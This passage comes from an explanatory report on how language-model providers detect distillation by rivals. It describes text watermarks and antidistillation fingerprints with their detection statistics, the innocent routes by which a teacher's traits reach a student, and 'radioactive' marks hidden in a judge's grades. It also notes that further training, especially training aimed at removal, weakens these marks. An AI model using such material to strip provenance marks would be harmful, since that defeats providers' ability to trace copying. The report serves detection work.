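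Account records make this test much stronger. If the provider had kept the answers it sent to the copier, and the copier had trained on a tenth of them, the probability fell below $10^{-30}$. The provider can run a weaker version of the test on a closed model, using only the text that model produces.

A mark like this identifies copying afterwards but, as Diao and colleagues point out, does not prevent it. In *TextSeal* (2026), student models improved about as much from marked reasoning traces as from unmarked ones.

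Later training can often weaken or remove the mark, according to 2025 research cited by Rawat and colleagues. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that a student the same size as its teacher kept most of the mark, with the detection rate falling from 98% to 92%. But that student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which an API customer doesn't get. In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model, *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that a learned mark lasts longer when the model has trained on more marked text. A model trained on a modest amount of copied text, then trained at length on other data, may therefore have little of the mark left to detect.

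Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to make the mark easier for a student to learn. They adapted antidistillation sampling, again with a small stand-in for the student. The method adjusts the teacher's preference for each token $k$ in proportion to

$$\Delta_k = q_k \big(\mathbb{1}[k \in G] - L\big),$$

where $q_k$ is the stand-in's probability for the token, $G$ is the green list and $L$ is the stand-in's total probability for green tokens. The older watermark favours all green tokens equally. This one concentrates on tokens the student is already likely to use.

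To test a suspect, the provider measures the green share $g$ of its predictions in $n$ different contexts. If the expected share is $\gamma$, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 50% and $g$ at 51%, the limit is 0.14 after 10,000 predictions and about two in a billion after 100,000.

Xu and colleagues trained 100 student models on watermarked maths solutions and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the provider saw only the student's text, and its stand-in model came from a different family than the student. The new method detected 55% of the watermarked students without a false alarm, compared with 24% for the older watermark. Because only 100 unmarked students were tested, the true false-alarm rate at that cut-off could still be as high as 3%. The watermark also made the teacher less accurate.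 It solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% at a lighter setting, so a provider would probably watermark only the answers it sends to suspected copiers. The watermark faded when the student also trained on unmarked answers.

Some providers already watermark ordinary output for other reasons. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises to mark the output of models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026, to meet European transparency rules. The campaigns that Anthropic counted in its September report ended in July, so the text they collected probably has no such mark. Android Authority reports that Claude's watermark is weaker in factual passages and hard to detect in short samples.

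### Innocent explanations

A student model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT may have learned the name from copied answers or from the many chatbot conversations people have posted online, so the name alone is weak evidence of copying. Stock phrases are only slightly better evidence. Rawat and colleagues found Llama 3.3's step headings in all 200 answers they checked, and "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. People also write that phrase, and a different prompt format can suppress these patterns.

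The stronger tests make coincidence unlikely, but they don't show how the teacher's text reached the student. Sander and colleagues note that people paid to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT, so a developer can train on its answers without knowing. Watermarks will also appear in text that people wrote themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release a person drafted could carry Claude's mark even if Claude only tidied or translated it.

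The table compares how well each test deals with three innocent or indirect routes. The entries are partly inferred from how the tests work.

| Test | Teacher's text on the public web | Shared base model | Copying through a third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Ruled out only if the earlier version had seen the same text | Ruled out if the earlier version is that base | Not ruled out |
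| Sentence patterns | Not ruled out | Less likely if students with different bases match the same teacher | Not ruled out |
| Watermark or fingerprint | Not ruled out if the public text is marked | Ruled out unless the base trained on marked text | Less likely, because the mark should fade at each step |

*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) offers some evidence on shared base models. Its classifier attributed two students of GPT models to GPT, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama.

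Copying through a third model is the hardest to rule out. If a company trains on R1's answers, and R1 learned some of its traits from o1, the company's model may resemble o1 even though the company never sent OpenAI a request. Rawat and colleagues also leave open which model their test would identify if one teacher model wrote the data and another rewrote it. Zhipu's use of Claude to clean reasoning could create this problem if another model wrote the original text.

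### Students trained on tasks and grades

Text-based evidence should be weaker for a student trained by reinforcement learning on the teacher's tasks or grades, because the student learns from its own attempts rather than from the teacher's wording. This is an inference, because none of these studies looked for an unmarked teacher's style in a student that received only that teacher's tasks or grades. Students trained with a discriminator are probably an exception, because the discriminator rewards them for sounding like the teacher.

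A provider can, however, put a mark in the grades themselves. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge score students' attempts from 0 to 100 and secretly favour certain harmless choices. Some tests used choices of form, such as double or single quotation marks, and others used ways of solving a problem, such as working from the top down or from the bottom up. If an attempt was good enough to score at least 60, the judge added five points for the favoured choice or subtracted five for its opposite. The student saw only the final score.

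Students trained on these scores made the favoured choices more often. With four choices marked at once, the increase was between 7.6 and 15.4 percentage points, depending on the student and judge, and accuracy hardly changed. Li and colleagues then tested eight marked students on questions outside the training data and detected all eight. They flagged none of the 40 models they tested from other families.

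This test needs nothing from the suspect except its answers, but it does need other models for comparison, since a student might tend to use double quotation marks anyway. The researchers compared each suspect with 100 models of the same family trained without the marked scores, so the strongest possible result is 1 in 101, far weaker than the 1 in 100,000 from marked text. Training 100 comparison models would be expensive for a large student, and impossible if its base model is private.

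Ordinary further training barely changed the marked problem-solving strategies, but training aimed at removing them cut the effect to 1.8 points. Honest customers would also receive the marked scores, and two equally good answers could be scored ten points apart.

Li and colleagues marked only grades, not tasks. A provider that kept the problems its model wrote could check whether the suspect model solves them unusually well compared with new problems of the same kind. Shared mistakes might be more revealing. If the provider's model wrote a wrong answer key and the suspect confidently gives the same wrong answer, the suspect may have trained on that task. The provider would still have to check that the task was never published and that other models don't make the same mistake.
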